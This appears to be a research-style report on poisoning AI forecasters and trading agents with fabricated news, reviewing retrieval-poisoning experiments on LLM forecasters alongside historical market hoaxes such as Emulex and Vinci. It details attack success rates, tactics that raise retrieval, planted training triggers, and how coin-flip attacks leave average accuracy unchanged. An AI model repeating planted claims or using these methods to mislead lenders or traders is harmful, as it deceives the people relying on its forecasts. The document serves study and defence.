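A monitor that reads today's news still interprets it using what its model learned in training. Suppose planted pages had taught the model that mid-sized haulage companies often fail, and its usual estimate of Halden's default risk rose from 3% to 4%. This wouldn't trigger an alert, because the threshold is 10%. But a news article has to multiply the odds of default by 3.6 to raise the estimate from 3% to 10%, and only by 2.7 to raise it from 4%. Weaker articles would therefore trigger alerts until the lender changed models. A credit officer who checked every article behind an alert wouldn't find the false claim in any of them.

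Training also influences which sources a model favors. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust* (2026) reports that models prefer some news outlets to others, and that swapping the outlets' names on the same stories noticeably changed which stories an agent selected. Instructing the model to be impartial may not prevent this. If outsiders could plant such a preference, an agent might select stories from a look-alike trade newspaper more often. The Boeing and Airbus results suggest that planting a preference is possible in principle, but that post-training might remove most of the effect.

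Halden would be a poor target for planted training data. A few dozen planted pages could outnumber the genuine ones, but models learn little about subjects that rarely appear in their training data, and the lender's monitor would retrieve newer articles anyway. A short seller who needs the estimate to jump on a particular morning would do better to publish a false story the night before. Governments can wait years, and they would publish most of this material for human readers anyway.

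Timing is less of a problem with a planted trigger, because an attacker could plant it years ahead and publish the phrase only when it was needed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that website owners could use such a trigger to stop models from using their pages. The lender would notice if its monitor produced gibberish, but if that happened on the day Halden missed a payment, the delay might be all that Halden's managers wanted.

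## How a fabricated article changes an AI forecast

A false article that a monitor finds through search can change a forecast the same morning. Two teams measured this effect in 2026 by adding invented news to archives and comparing AI forecasts made with and without it.

Accurate AI forecasts are also becoming easier to get. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that models like ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialized systems from companies such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus, but by a margin that could easily be chance. Four of the professionals did beat every individual bot.

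### From a question to one number

Suppose Halden's lender asks whether the company will miss a debt payment by June 30. A system like the one Lu and Zhang tested searches for articles, drops the less relevant ones and has a model reduce each remaining article to at most eight bullet points. The model then lists at least three reasons for each answer, rates their strength and gives a probability. If its five forecasts are 4%, 3%, 12%, 5% and 6%, the system reports the median, 5%.

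Researchers usually grade such forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 14% forecast that Halden will default scores 0.14² = 0.0196 if Halden pays and 0.86² = 0.7396 if it defaults. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Turning off search would keep planted articles out, but it would also make forecasts much less accurate. On questions from prediction markets, Alur and colleagues report a score of 0.116 (lower is better) for a model without search and 0.085 for one that could search repeatedly and adapt each query to what it had already found.

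### Lu and Zhang's experiment

Lu and Zhang used 500 ForecastBench questions whose answers were already known. For each question, their system could search an archive of 17.4 million news articles, but only those that a crawler had collected in the 60 days before the forecast date. Small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters made the forecasts. A language model wrote the false articles in the style of ordinary news, without mentioning the forecasting question, and the team added them to its own copy of the archive.

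The table gives results for the standard version of the system, with false articles that all pointed toward "yes".

| What the team added | Forecasts that crossed 50% |
|---|---|
| One false article | 56% of those below 50% |
| Three false articles | 70% |
| Five false articles | 74% |
| Ten false articles | 89% |
| Five balanced articles on the same topic | 30% |
| Nothing (a second run of the same system) | 12%, from chance alone |

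The second run measures the noise floor, the amount by which forecasts change when nothing else does, which averaged 6 percentage points. The balanced articles are a placebo, but they still had an effect because these small models tended to raise their estimates whenever they read more news, whatever it contained. The average forecast was 20% when the system kept no articles and 46% when it kept three to five.

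Subtracting the placebo result leaves an effect of 44 percentage points for five false articles. Lu and Zhang had no placebo for a single article, but the effect of one article was probably between 26 points (56 minus 30) and 44 points (56 minus 12), which is still large for one page of text.

These forecasters were poor even before the attack. The standard version scored 0.250 with genuine news, the same as always answering 50%, and 0.159 without news. Only 15% of the questions resolved "yes", so always answering 15% would have scored 0.127. A system already misled by genuine news may also be easier to mislead with false news, so we can't assume that a commercial forecaster would react as strongly.

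#### Publisher labels and stricter filtering

Lu and Zhang labeled the same articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure websites or the outlets that appeared most often in the archive. The forecasts moved toward the false claim by 21.5, 21.2 and 21.4 percentage points, respectively. The model never considered the publisher in its written reasoning. The summaries may be partly responsible, because the model's instructions called for specific facts but not for who had reported them. However, *In Agents We Trust* found that swapping outlets' names changed which stories an agent selected.

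The team also tried to build a more careful forecaster. It kept at most five articles instead of ten, required a relevance score of at least 5 instead of 4, and told the model to be skeptical of reports from a single source. The score on genuine news improved from 0.250 to 0.184, but the forecaster became easier to manipulate. Five false articles moved its forecast by 22 points after subtracting the placebo's effect, compared with 18 for the standard version.

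The false articles passed the stricter filter because they had been written to address the question. They averaged 5.8 out of 6 for relevance, while genuine articles averaged 3.4, so the filter mostly removed genuine news. False articles took up about 3.7 of the five places in the careful version and 4.1 of the ten in the standard one. Lu and Zhang changed the instructions and the filter together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the filter's effect, but the change in the mix of articles is a convincing explanation.

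#### The Tether question

One of the 500 questions was whether Tether, a company that issues a digital currency pegged to the dollar, would be insolvent in 2025. A prediction market gave a 9% chance, and Lu and Zhang's standard system gave 15%. The team then added five false articles about missing reserves and regulators' findings. All five passed the relevance filter, and the forecast rose to 95%. The model's reasoning described the reports as "recent confirmed developments" and disregarded how rarely such things happen. The question resolved "no", so the Brier score worsened from 0.02 to 0.90.

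Repetition can explain such a large change. The odds rose from 3:17 to 19:1, a factor of about 108. If the five articles contributed equally, each multiplied the odds by about 2.5, so one article alone would have raised the forecast from 15% to about 31%. Multiplying five times makes sense if five reporters found evidence independently, but all five articles had the same author.

### Newer models and a single article

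Zhang and Stadie tested whether better models are harder to fool, using Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. These models are far more capable than the ones Lu and Zhang used, though stronger ones are available as of December 2026. They used 183 questions about stock returns and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic data. For each question, they had a language model write one article about an invented event.

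The first test placed the article directly in the model's context, at the top of five passages, to measure how the model reacts to an article it has definitely read. The article reversed 82% of the stock forecasts and 74% of the prediction-market forecasts that had opposed it. On stocks, individual models ranged from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash to 97% for Grok 4.20. Simply running the system again reversed 17% of opposing stock forecasts.

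The stock result may be slightly too high, because the team kept an article only if it had already moved another model's forecast in the intended direction. They didn't require this of the prediction-market articles, although a model did screen those for strength.

To check whether any new article would have the same effect, Zhang and Stadie put a genuine article in the same position. It changed 22% of stock decisions, while the false article changed 64%. On prediction-market questions, the figures were 17% and 52%. They conclude that about a third of the effect comes from adding a document and the rest from the invented claim.

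However, the team wrote each false article to push a particular forecast in a chosen direction, whereas the genuine article was just another piece of news from the same weeks. A true report of an equally dramatic event should also change forecasts, and might have changed just as many. The control shows that the models respond to the content of an article, but not that they respond more to false claims than to true ones.

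A third team, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), got a similar result with a different model. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, they inserted one misleading article into each of 489 forecasting questions and gave the questions to an 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically for forecasting. Despite this training, the model adopted the false evidence and openly cited it on 81% of the questions. On another 15%, it mentioned the article but resisted it.

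### When the system searches for itself

In practice, an attacker can't place an article in the system's context and has to hope that the system finds it. Zhang and Stadie therefore added the fabricated articles to an archive and let three kinds of system search it.

The simplest system searched once, read five passages and made one forecast. The second followed the published design of Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, with ten agents and a supervisor. The third followed xAI's Grok system. xAI gave its model the question and standard search tools, generated eight forecasts and averaged them, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

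The table shows the share of opposing forecasts that reversed. "Placed" means the team gave the system the article, and "searched" means the system had to find it.

| Topic | Single search, placed | Single search, searched | AIA design, placed | AIA design, searched | Grok design, placed | Grok design, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 80% | 33% | 54% | 33% | 93% | 41% |
| Sports | 51% | 16% | 31% | 22% | 33% | 26% |
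| Politics | 88% | 31% | 63% | 63% | 77% | 74% |
| Economic data | 83% | 30% | 62% | 46% | 69% | 57% |

The single search found the false article in 17% to 33% of runs, depending on the topic, compared with 88% to 98% for the AIA design and 83% to 97% for the Grok design. On most topics, the larger systems were less likely to follow an article they had read, but they found the false article so much more often that they were more likely to reverse their forecasts when they searched for themselves.

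This is probably because they run many searches. Ten agents ask about different aspects of a company, so at least one is likely to ask a question that the article answers. In a further test that supports this explanation, the single search found a lone article about an invented event in 25% of runs. When four articles covered the event from different angles, it found at least one of them in 59% of runs. Four articles written from the same angle did no better than one.

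A system counted as having found the article if even one of its agents did, so an article "found in nine out of ten runs" could have barely influenced the average. On political questions, the AIA design reversed 63% of opposing forecasts whether the team placed the article in front of every agent or let the agents search, which suggests that most agents usually found it. On stocks, the rate fell from 54% to 33% when the agents had to search, so the article probably reached fewer of them.

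For stocks, 33% of opposing forecasts reversed with both the single search and the AIA design, but for different reasons. The single search found the article in 17% of runs, and about 80% of opposing forecasts reversed in those runs, which accounts for roughly 14 percentage points. In the other 83% of runs, about 20% reversed without the article, which adds 17 points. More than half of the single search's reversals therefore came from ordinary instability in the forecasts. The AIA design missed the article in only 12% of runs, so most of its reversals came from the article.

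The choice of model also matters. The Grok design in the table used Grok 4.20, while the AIA design used three other models. When Zhang and Stadie ran both designs with Grok 4.20 and gave both the article, the designs reversed 96% and 93% of the stock forecasts that had opposed it. With the other three models, the figures were 54% and 60%. Averaging several forecasts gives little protection if the underlying model follows the article almost every time.

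Sports questions were the hardest to manipulate, perhaps because a single piece of news rarely decides a match. Abundant genuine coverage also made manipulation harder. On questions about whether a price would pass a certain level, genuine price reports ranked above the false article, so the single search found it in only 5% of runs. When the team placed the article in the model's context, it still reversed 88% of opposing forecasts.

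Zhang and Stadie attacked rebuilt versions of the two companies' systems, not the live ones. The rebuilt versions searched frozen archives of about 3,000 to 4,500 passages each instead of the web, and the rebuilt Grok could not search X or run code. Stadie was one of the two lead authors on Bridgewater's own report, so the AIA rebuild is probably faithful to the design. But the original system searched what that report calls "high-quality news sources", including an internal collection. An article on an unknown website might never get into such a collection, so the real system might find it less often than the rebuilt one.

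### Why the models didn't reject the article

Zhang and Stadie showed four of the models each passage separately and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the false articles, but also 46% of the genuine ones. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every false article and 68% of the genuine ones.

Such a test is almost useless when false articles are rare. If one article in 100 is false, the models will flag that one and about 45 genuine articles, so a flagged article has about a 2% chance of being false. A model's training data end before the news it is judging, so a surprising true event looks much like an invented one.

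However, when Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of the five passages was false, the models identified it in 94% of cases. They seem able to judge which article looks most suspicious, but not whether it is suspicious enough to reject. Operators of a working monitor can't give it the same hint, because they don't know how many of its articles are false.

When the task was to forecast, the models' responses rarely addressed whether the invented event was real. In the single-search system, 95% of the written explanations cited the event as a reason for the forecast and only 6% expressed any doubt that it was real, even though the prompt included a warning that the evidence might be unreliable and an instruction to weigh it critically.

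The AIA design's supervisor questioned the article more often, noting in 29% of attacked runs that the event came from a single report or was missing from other coverage. But in the rebuilt system, the supervisor could replace the agents' average only when it was highly confident, which happened in 10 of the 300 runs where the article was supplied directly. When the system ran its own searches, the supervisor replaced the average in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those replacements moved the forecast toward the article. In all 11, the supervisor's own searches had returned the same false report.

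More reasoning might not solve the problem either. Sarfati and colleagues made a larger forecasting model answer without first writing out its reasoning. On about two-thirds of ordinary questions, it gave the same answer as it usually did after reasoning. They didn't repeat this test with false articles, but if the answer is already set before the model writes out its reasoning, that reasoning may mostly justify the answer.

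The explanations still help show what went wrong. In Sarfati and colleagues' test, the model adopted the misleading article without mentioning it on only 2.5% of questions. A credit officer who read the explanation for Halden's 14% would therefore usually find the cancelled contract mentioned. Explanations were less reliable when the team removed a genuine article. In 23% of the cases where this changed the forecast by more than five points, the reasoning did not change.

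### Two articles that contradict each other

The models didn't hedge when Zhang and Stadie gave them two contradictory false articles. Their forecasts even became more decisive.

The test covered 41 stock questions. Without any false articles, 68% of the single-search forecasts were too small for a user to act on. With both false articles in the context, only 31% were too small, and the typical forecast was nearly twice as large. The forecasts followed the first article's direction in 44% of cases, down from 86% when that article appeared alone.

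Moving an article to the top increased the share of forecasts that followed it by only about nine percentage points on average, but the order of the articles could change an individual forecast a great deal. In one example, the forecast was a gain of 0.6% with no false news, a gain of 4.0% with the favorable article first, and a loss of 6.5% with the unfavorable article first.

The AIA design did somewhat better because some of its agents followed one article and some the other, so their forecasts partly cancelled out. Even so, the share of its forecasts that were too small to act on fell from 76% without false news to 61% with it.

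The form of the question may have contributed to this false confidence. The model had to give a single expected return and was instructed never to refuse a numeric answer. It could still have answered close to zero, but it had no way to say that a large gain and a large loss had both become more likely. Zhang and Stadie didn't run the two-article test on yes-or-no questions, where an answer near 50% is an easy way to express doubt.

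### How average accuracy can hide an attack

An attack may not make forecasts worse if the attacker is right about as often as the forecaster, so an operator who looks only for worse forecasts could miss it.

Suppose an attacker publishes false articles about 100 stocks and tosses a coin for each stock to decide whether to argue that it will rise or fall. The attacker happens to be right about 50 stocks and wrong about the other 50.

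| | Correct when the attacker is right (50 stocks) | Correct when the attacker is wrong (50 stocks) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false articles | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| With false articles | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The total doesn't change, but the AI's forecasts now match the attacker's bets on 80 stocks instead of 50, so anyone who trades on them is mostly making those same bets.

Zhang and Stadie's stock results follow this pattern closely. Overall accuracy rose from 48% to 52%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the article's direction was right, accuracy rose from 46% to 86%, and when it was wrong, accuracy fell from 50% to 15%. An operator could find this split only by knowing which forecasts had relied on a false article.

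This works only because the forecaster was little better than a coin toss at predicting short-term stock movements. If it had started with 35 correct answers in each of the two groups of 50, its total would have fallen from 70 to 50, and the operator would have had a good chance of noticing.

In Lu and Zhang's results, false articles could either worsen or improve a forecaster's score, depending on which answer they argued for. When five false articles argued against the careful forecaster's original answer, its Brier score (lower is better) doubled from 0.184 to 0.372. When the articles always argued for "no", the score improved slightly, to 0.177, because 85% of the questions resolved "no".

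### What a frozen archive leaves out

In both studies, the archive contained no denials of the invented events. One of the Tether articles reported a bankruptcy filing. In reality, the company would presumably have denied it within hours, reporters would have looked for the court records, and traders would have noticed that the currency was still worth a dollar. Lu and Zhang's false articles could be up to 20 days old by the forecast date, long enough for a correction to appear. The experiments therefore probably overstate how long a false report about a well-known company would affect forecasts. They are more realistic for the first few hours after publication, and for companies like Halden that few reporters follow.

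Both teams also simplified search by inserting articles directly into their archives. This avoided the delay before a real search engine finds a new page and the risk that it ranks an unknown site too low to matter. Retrieval rates depended heavily on the setup. Lu and Zhang's system collected 20 candidate articles per question and retrieved 84% of the planted ones. Zhang and Stadie's single-search systems read only five passages and, across all 183 stock questions, found the false article in 2% to 15% of runs, depending on the search method.

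Other simplifications may have made the attacks weaker than real ones. Neither research group tailored its articles to a particular search system, and some of Lu and Zhang's articles contained obvious mistakes, such as reporting a sports team's results for a season that hadn't started. Both groups also tested defenses, which helped against a single article but failed against a more determined attacker.

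Neither team tested a live forecaster, since that would have required publishing false news about real companies where investors could read it. The hot-dog and Apollo-9 tests showed that live chatbots can find and repeat planted pages, but neither test involved probabilities. A changed forecast doesn't always change a decision, since a fund might, for example, already hold as much of a stock as its rules allow. Wang and Saxena therefore measured the decisions of trading agents directly.

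## False headlines that moved markets

Fraudsters, hackers and careless editors have repeatedly moved share prices with false news. Regulators, courts and economists later reconstructed several of these episodes almost minute by minute. Most of the episodes happened before traders used language models, so the false reports had to deceive journalists and traders, and perhaps much cruder news-reading programs.

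### Emulex, 2000

In August 2000, Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student in California, bet against the technology company Emulex by selling 3,000 borrowed shares at an average of $80. Within a week the price had passed $113, and he faced a loss of more than $97,000. Jakob had recently worked for Internet Wire, a press release distributor. On the evening of August 24 he emailed the distributor under an alias, posing as an Emulex representative, and told it to issue an attached press release. The US markets regulator, the SEC, sued him a week later (SEC, 2000).

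Internet Wire issued the release at 9:30 the next morning. In it, Jakob claimed that the SEC was investigating Emulex's accounts, that the chief executive had resigned and that a reported profit was really a loss. The shares crashed only after a news service ran a headline based on the release at 10:13. They fell from $103.94 to $43 in the next 16 minutes, and Emulex lost $2.2 billion in market value. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex told it the release was false. The shares closed at $105.75.

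Jakob closed his original bet just before the halt, with a profit of over $54,000. Minutes later he bought 3,500 shares, which he sold on August 28 for a gain of over $186,000. More than three-quarters of his profit came from the recovery. A fast correction limits the damage, but a hoaxer who knows it is coming can profit from it too.

Under the civil settlement that the SEC (2001) announced, Jakob had to give up about $353,000, covering his gains, the losses he had avoided and interest, and pay a penalty of $102,642. The hoax had left him about $338,000 better off and the settlement cost him about $456,000, so these payments alone would have deterred him only if he had put his chance of getting caught at about 74% or more. The criminal case changed that calculation, because a judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison and he had agreed to pay victims more than $100 million (SEC, *Defendant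 in Emulex Hoax Sentenced*, 2001).

### United Airlines, 2008

The United Airlines case involved an accurate but old news story. In December 2002, the Chicago Tribune reported that the airline's parent company was filing for bankruptcy. On Sunday, September 7, 2008, an undated copy of the story appeared among the most-viewed business stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the Sun-Sentinel soon admitted republishing it by mistake.

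*The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reconstructs what happened next from press reports. Google News' crawler found the page and indexed it. On Monday, an employee of a financial information company who was searching the web for recent bankruptcies mistook the article for news and sent a summary to Bloomberg's professional service at about 10:53. United's shares fell from $11.85 at 10:57 to $3 at 11:00. Bloomberg's own news headline appeared three minutes later. Nasdaq halted trading at 11:07, and Bloomberg reported United's denial at 11:16.

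An automatic monitor could easily make the same mistake. If it dated articles by when it crawled them, as Lu and Zhang did, a six-year-old story would look new. The article did contain a clue, a share price of 97 cents when the shares were trading at around $12.

United's shares closed 11.2% down, although everyone could know by then that the story was old. To find out how long the effect lasted, Carvalho and colleagues estimated what the shares would have done without it:

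United's return = c + β₁ × market return + β₂ × airline return + β₃ × change in oil price + error

where every term except c and the error is an amount above the risk-free interest rate. They fitted the constants to data from before the episode, then put in the actual movements of the market, other airlines and oil during the following days. After three trading sessions, United was still more than two standard deviations below the predicted price. It reached that price only on the seventh day.

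The team tested several explanations, including doubts about the health of US banks, and found support for none. The model explains only about 40% of the variation in United's returns, and this was one company in the week before Lehman Brothers collapsed, so something else may have held the price down. Still, the case is a reason to doubt that prices always recover within hours of a correction.

Shares in four other large US airlines also fell, by between 25.6% and 31.8% at their lowest, according to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics. *Sell the rumour, buy the fact?* (Marshall, Visaltanachoti and Cooper, 2014) puts the temporary loss across airlines and United's suppliers at $4.2 billion. It found that these other companies recovered quickly, whereas Carvalho and colleagues found lasting effects on the four airlines. Marshall and colleagues used broad industry indices, in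 which a few airlines count for less, so the two teams measured different things.

### Vinci, 2016

At 16:05 on November 22, 2016, Bloomberg and other news agencies received an email that looked like a press release from Vinci, a French construction company. The sender claimed that Vinci had found large accounting irregularities, would report a loss and had dismissed its finance director. Two journalists on Bloomberg's Speed Desk in Paris, which turns press releases into one-line alerts, published the first alert at 16:06:04 without having read the whole 590-word release. Vinci's shares fell 18.28% in the eight minutes after the alerts, according to *Décision n° 18 du 11 décembre 2019* by the AMF, the French markets regulator.

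The release had the right layout and named the company's real executives and auditors, but it came from vinci.group, a domain that did not belong to Vinci. Bloomberg's software marked emails from unregistered senders in red. However, Bloomberg had registered only eight of the 40 companies in France's main share index, so most genuine releases triggered the same warning. This made the warning easy to ignore, and a journalist could dismiss it with one click. One of the two journalists did not use the software at all.

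At 16:08, a colleague who used to cover Vinci remembered a fake Vinci release that Bloomberg had received in 2014, and noticed the wrong domain. A Vinci spokesman denied the story by phone at 16:10, and Bloomberg published its first correction at 16:14:07.

At 16:27, Bloomberg received a second fake release, sent from another look-alike domain, in which "Vinci" indignantly denied the first. The sender denied that the finance director had lost his job but also mentioned information leaked from Vinci's offices, so a reader might have suspected that the accounting problems were real. Vinci posted its real denial on its website at 17:02. For the 35 minutes in between, a monitor checking the story against a written company statement could have found only the fake one.

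The shares closed 3.78% down, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Arrêt du 16 septembre 2021* (2021), although the AMF has put the fall at more than 4%. The court also records that prosecutors closed their criminal inquiry without identifying who sent the email, so we don't know whether anyone profited. Only Bloomberg, the news agency that the hoaxers had deceived, received a large penalty. The AMF fined it €5 million for publishing without checking, and an appeal court reduced this to €3 million. France's highest court upheld the lower fine in *Freedom of the press and the protection of financial markets* (2024). The two journalists received bonuses of €3,000 and €2,000, instead of €4,500 and €3,000.

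### The Associated Press tweet and the role of algorithms

At 1:07:50 p.m. on April 23, 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account tweeted that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*, using Reuters data, reports that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost $136.5 billion in value in three minutes. The Dow Jones index fell 143.5 points, or 0.98%. The Associated Press (2013) published a denial at 1:12, and prices recovered almost as fast as they had fallen. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes that the claim never appeared on the agency's news wire, so subscribers to the wire had a quick way to check it.

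The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported Bashar al-Assad's government, appears to have acted for political reasons. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* mentions the White House hoax but does not mention anyone trading on it. Two of the men facing charges were still at large in 2018, according to The Washington Times (2018).

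People in the market blamed automated trading. Firstpost's *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack, US regulator says* (2013) reports that the head of the US derivatives regulator cited the episode as a reason to consider regulating such trading. The suspicion was reasonable, because trading programs had been processing news for years. Gandel's *Tweet Retreat* (2013) explains that Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters sold versions of their articles that tagged words as positive or negative, and a trading program could add up the scores. The technology company Streambase had let clients include tweets since 2009. A Harvard professor estimated in 2012 that nearly a third of high-frequency trading firms, which trade in fractions of a second, were considering using material such as news articles.

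The timing suggests that people traded first. Eric Hunsader, whose firm Nanex analyzes market data, told Gandel that high-frequency trading programs did not react until 15 seconds after the tweet, although most of them respond to data within milliseconds. He thinks humans started selling and programs designed to follow the market then joined in. A trader quoted in The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013) said that high-frequency traders also cancel their orders at the first sign of trouble. With fewer buyers left, each sale lowers the price further.

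The tweet could have deceived only a program that trades on text. A program that follows falling prices would have sold after any sudden wave of selling. Hunsader's timing is evidence that programs were not trading on the tweet's text, though not proof, since a text-reading program might wait for prices to confirm its interpretation. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, an article by Tero Karppi and Kate Crawford, concludes that causal claims are difficult because everything happened so quickly and the algorithms are secret. Automated trading probably made the fall steeper, but nobody has shown that a program reading the tweet started it.

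The evidence from the other cases is no stronger. Carvalho and colleagues cite Lei and Li's study of the United crash, which found that traders rushed to buy and sell on several exchanges at once, making more frequent but not larger trades. Fast programs would trade this way, but so could people using modern trading software. In the United and Vinci cases, people also made the crucial mistake of passing a bad report to traders.

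Counting negative words captures some information. Carvalho and colleagues describe work by Paul Tetlock and others, who found that a larger share of negative words in news about a company predicted lower earnings, and that prices took a day to respond. But a program that only counts words would rate "no explosion, and the president is not injured" almost as negative as the original claim. Language models can understand a denial, although *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) found that three models each sold their entire position after reading the fake Emulex release.

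### An image of the Pentagon

On May 22, 2023, an image that seemed to show an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. The image was probably AI-generated, and one account that shared it posed as a Bloomberg news feed and had a paid verification badge. CNN reported that the Dow Jones index fell about 80 points (roughly 0.25%) between 10:06 and 10:10 and had fully recovered by 10:13. The local fire department did not publicly deny the explosion until 10:27, but anyone near the Pentagon could see that nothing had happened, so traders had other ways to learn that the claim was false.

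### The tariff headline of April 2025

US share prices had been falling for days when a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, whether President Trump would consider a 90-day pause in his new tariffs. Hassett answered that the president would decide. Less than two hours later, a headline credited Hassett with saying that Trump was considering such a pause for every country except China. *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause* (Czopek, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, traces how the headline spread on April 7.

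| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 8:30 | Hassett gives the interview |
| 10:09 | The market starts to rise |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, a small X account, posts the headline |
| 10:13 | "Walter Bloomberg", an X account with about 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, repeats it |
| 10:14 | The website ForexLive warns that the source is unclear, and at about this time CNBC's anchors mention the claim on air |
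| Soon afterward | CNBC shows it in an on-screen banner, and Reuters publishes a story crediting CNBC |
| 10:33 | A CNBC reporter relays a White House denial |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X also denies it |

NPR reports that the market swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18. *How a false headline about a tariff 'pause' triggered a wild stock market jump* (Jones, 2025) reports that the Dow Jones index went from a loss of 1,700 points to a gain of more than 800, then back to a loss of 629. CNBC corrected its report, and Reuters withdrew its story.

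By 10:30, a monitor that counted sources could have found the same claim from several X accounts, a business television channel and an international news agency. Reuters had relied on CNBC, and CNBC had no confirmation from the White House, so these sources did not corroborate one another. The rise in share prices was not independent evidence either if traders were buying because of the headline, although the owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told The Wall Street Journal that the market's movement was a reason to believe it.

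The origin of the headline is still unclear. Hammer Capital claimed to be repeating what trading desks had been sending out since 10:09, but it gave no names. Its account fits the rise in prices before its post. Someone may have misunderstood Hassett or exaggerated his answer. Someone could also have bought shares and then spread the headline on purpose, but nobody has shown that it was a plant. Trading records from the minutes before 10:09 might settle the question, but public posts can't.

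Two days later, Trump announced a 90-day delay for some tariffs on all countries except China. The White House was right that Hassett had not made the statement in the false headline, but a forecaster who believed the headline and ignored the denial would have correctly predicted a pause.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Where the report entered | First price move | Largest move | Denial or correction | Known profit and penalty |
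|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex, 2000 | Press-release service | Crash after a news headline 43 minutes later | −59% | 16 minutes after the headline | About $241,000; prison, repayment and a civil penalty |
| United Airlines, 2008 | Newspaper website, then Google News | 4 minutes after the summary reached Bloomberg's service | −76% | 23 minutes after the summary | No known profit or penalty |
| Associated Press, 2013 | Hijacked Twitter account | High-speed traders reacted after 15 seconds | −0.98% (Dow) | About 4 minutes | No known profit; criminal charges |
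| Vinci, 2016 | Email to news agencies | Within minutes of the first alert | −18% | 8 minutes after the first alert | Profit unknown; €3 million fine for Bloomberg |
| Pentagon image, 2023 | Twitter accounts | Within minutes | About −0.25% (Dow) | Official denial 17 minutes after the low | No known profit or penalty |
| Tariff pause, 2025 | Unclear, then X | 2 minutes before the first known post | $2.4 trillion swing | 22 minutes after the first post | No known profit or penalty |

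In nearly every case, the false report spread through a channel that people trusted or mistook for one they trusted. Jakob's release had been public for 43 minutes before a news service picked it up. The share price may have slipped a little in that time, since it had been above $113 the day before, but the crash came afterward. In 2015, according to Jones, Twitter's shares rose more than 8% after a fake story about a $31 billion takeover offer, formatted to look like Bloomberg News. A prominent channel can move prices even when the news is true and old. Carvalho and colleagues cite a study by Huberman and Regev of the biotechnology company EntreMed, whose shares soared after a front-page New York Times article about a discovery that the journal Nature had published more than five months earlier.

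Attackers who target an AI system may not need to hijack a trusted account like the Associated Press's, because publisher labels made almost no difference to the forecasts in Lu and Zhang's experiment. They might only need to publish a page that the monitor will retrieve.

The claims were also about events such as a bankruptcy or an attack on the president, and a trader who waited for confirmation risked selling too late. Bloomberg's journalists were under similar pressure to publish before their competitors. But the AMF argued that the Vinci release called for more care because the news was so serious and came during trading hours.

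Prices usually recovered quickly because someone with direct knowledge could deny the claim and traders had reason to listen, but they sometimes began to recover before the denial. United's shares had already climbed from $3 to about $8 when Nasdaq halted trading, nine minutes before Bloomberg reported the airline's denial. Some buyers had presumably noticed that the story was old or thought the price had fallen too far. A lender's default estimate for Halden has no buyers to correct it, so it would stay at 14% until someone checked the article or the monitor found a correction.

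These cases are also easier to reconstruct than most because the false reports caused sudden, visible price movements and someone exposed them. Some attempts achieve much less, such as the fake Vinci release of 2014. If a false report moved one small company's shares by 3% and nobody corrected it, it would probably not appear in any such list.

### Deceptive articles about smaller companies

An SEC investigation of investment websites let economists study slower manipulation. Companies or their promoters had paid for favorable articles, mostly about small companies, by writers who posed as independent investors. In April 2017 the SEC announced cases against 27 people and firms. The articles misled readers about who had paid for them, though not every statement in them was necessarily false.

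Shimon Kogan, Tobias Moskowitz and Marina Niessner found in *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (2023) that the fraudulent articles had raised share prices and trading by individual investors. After the SEC's announcement, trading in response to all articles on these platforms, including honest ones, fell, and for small companies the drop was 23.5%. Investors could not tell which articles were honest, so they reacted less to all of them, much as Halden's lender would have to if false insolvency reports became common.

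*Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction* (Jonathan Clarke and colleagues, 2021) compared such articles with legitimate ones on the investment site Seeking Alpha. The fraudulent articles attracted more attention, and commenters showed no sign of recognizing them as fraudulent, but the articles moved prices less than legitimate ones did. Investors as a group therefore seem to have discounted them somewhat. Both studies cover only schemes that the SEC uncovered, in some cases years after the articles had appeared. A false story about Halden might go undetected that long too, because few reporters or investors would have any reason to check it.

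## How AI trading agents respond to fabricated news

In most of these cases, people decided whether to act on the false report. Small investors can now leave that decision to a language model. Since July 2026, all of Robinhood's US customers have been able to let an agent trade options (contracts to buy or sell shares at a fixed price) as well as shares. The broker reports more than 150,000 agent accounts, but that figure doesn't show how many of the agents read news or how much money they control.

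A customer connects a language model to a brokerage account, and software collects prices, technical indicators and news about each stock. The model reads these and replies with an order to buy, sell or hold. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents, which builders of real agents often copy. Fourteen of the designs use news as an input, and 12 use models from the GPT-4 family. No design both records where a news report came from and looks for a second source before acting on it.

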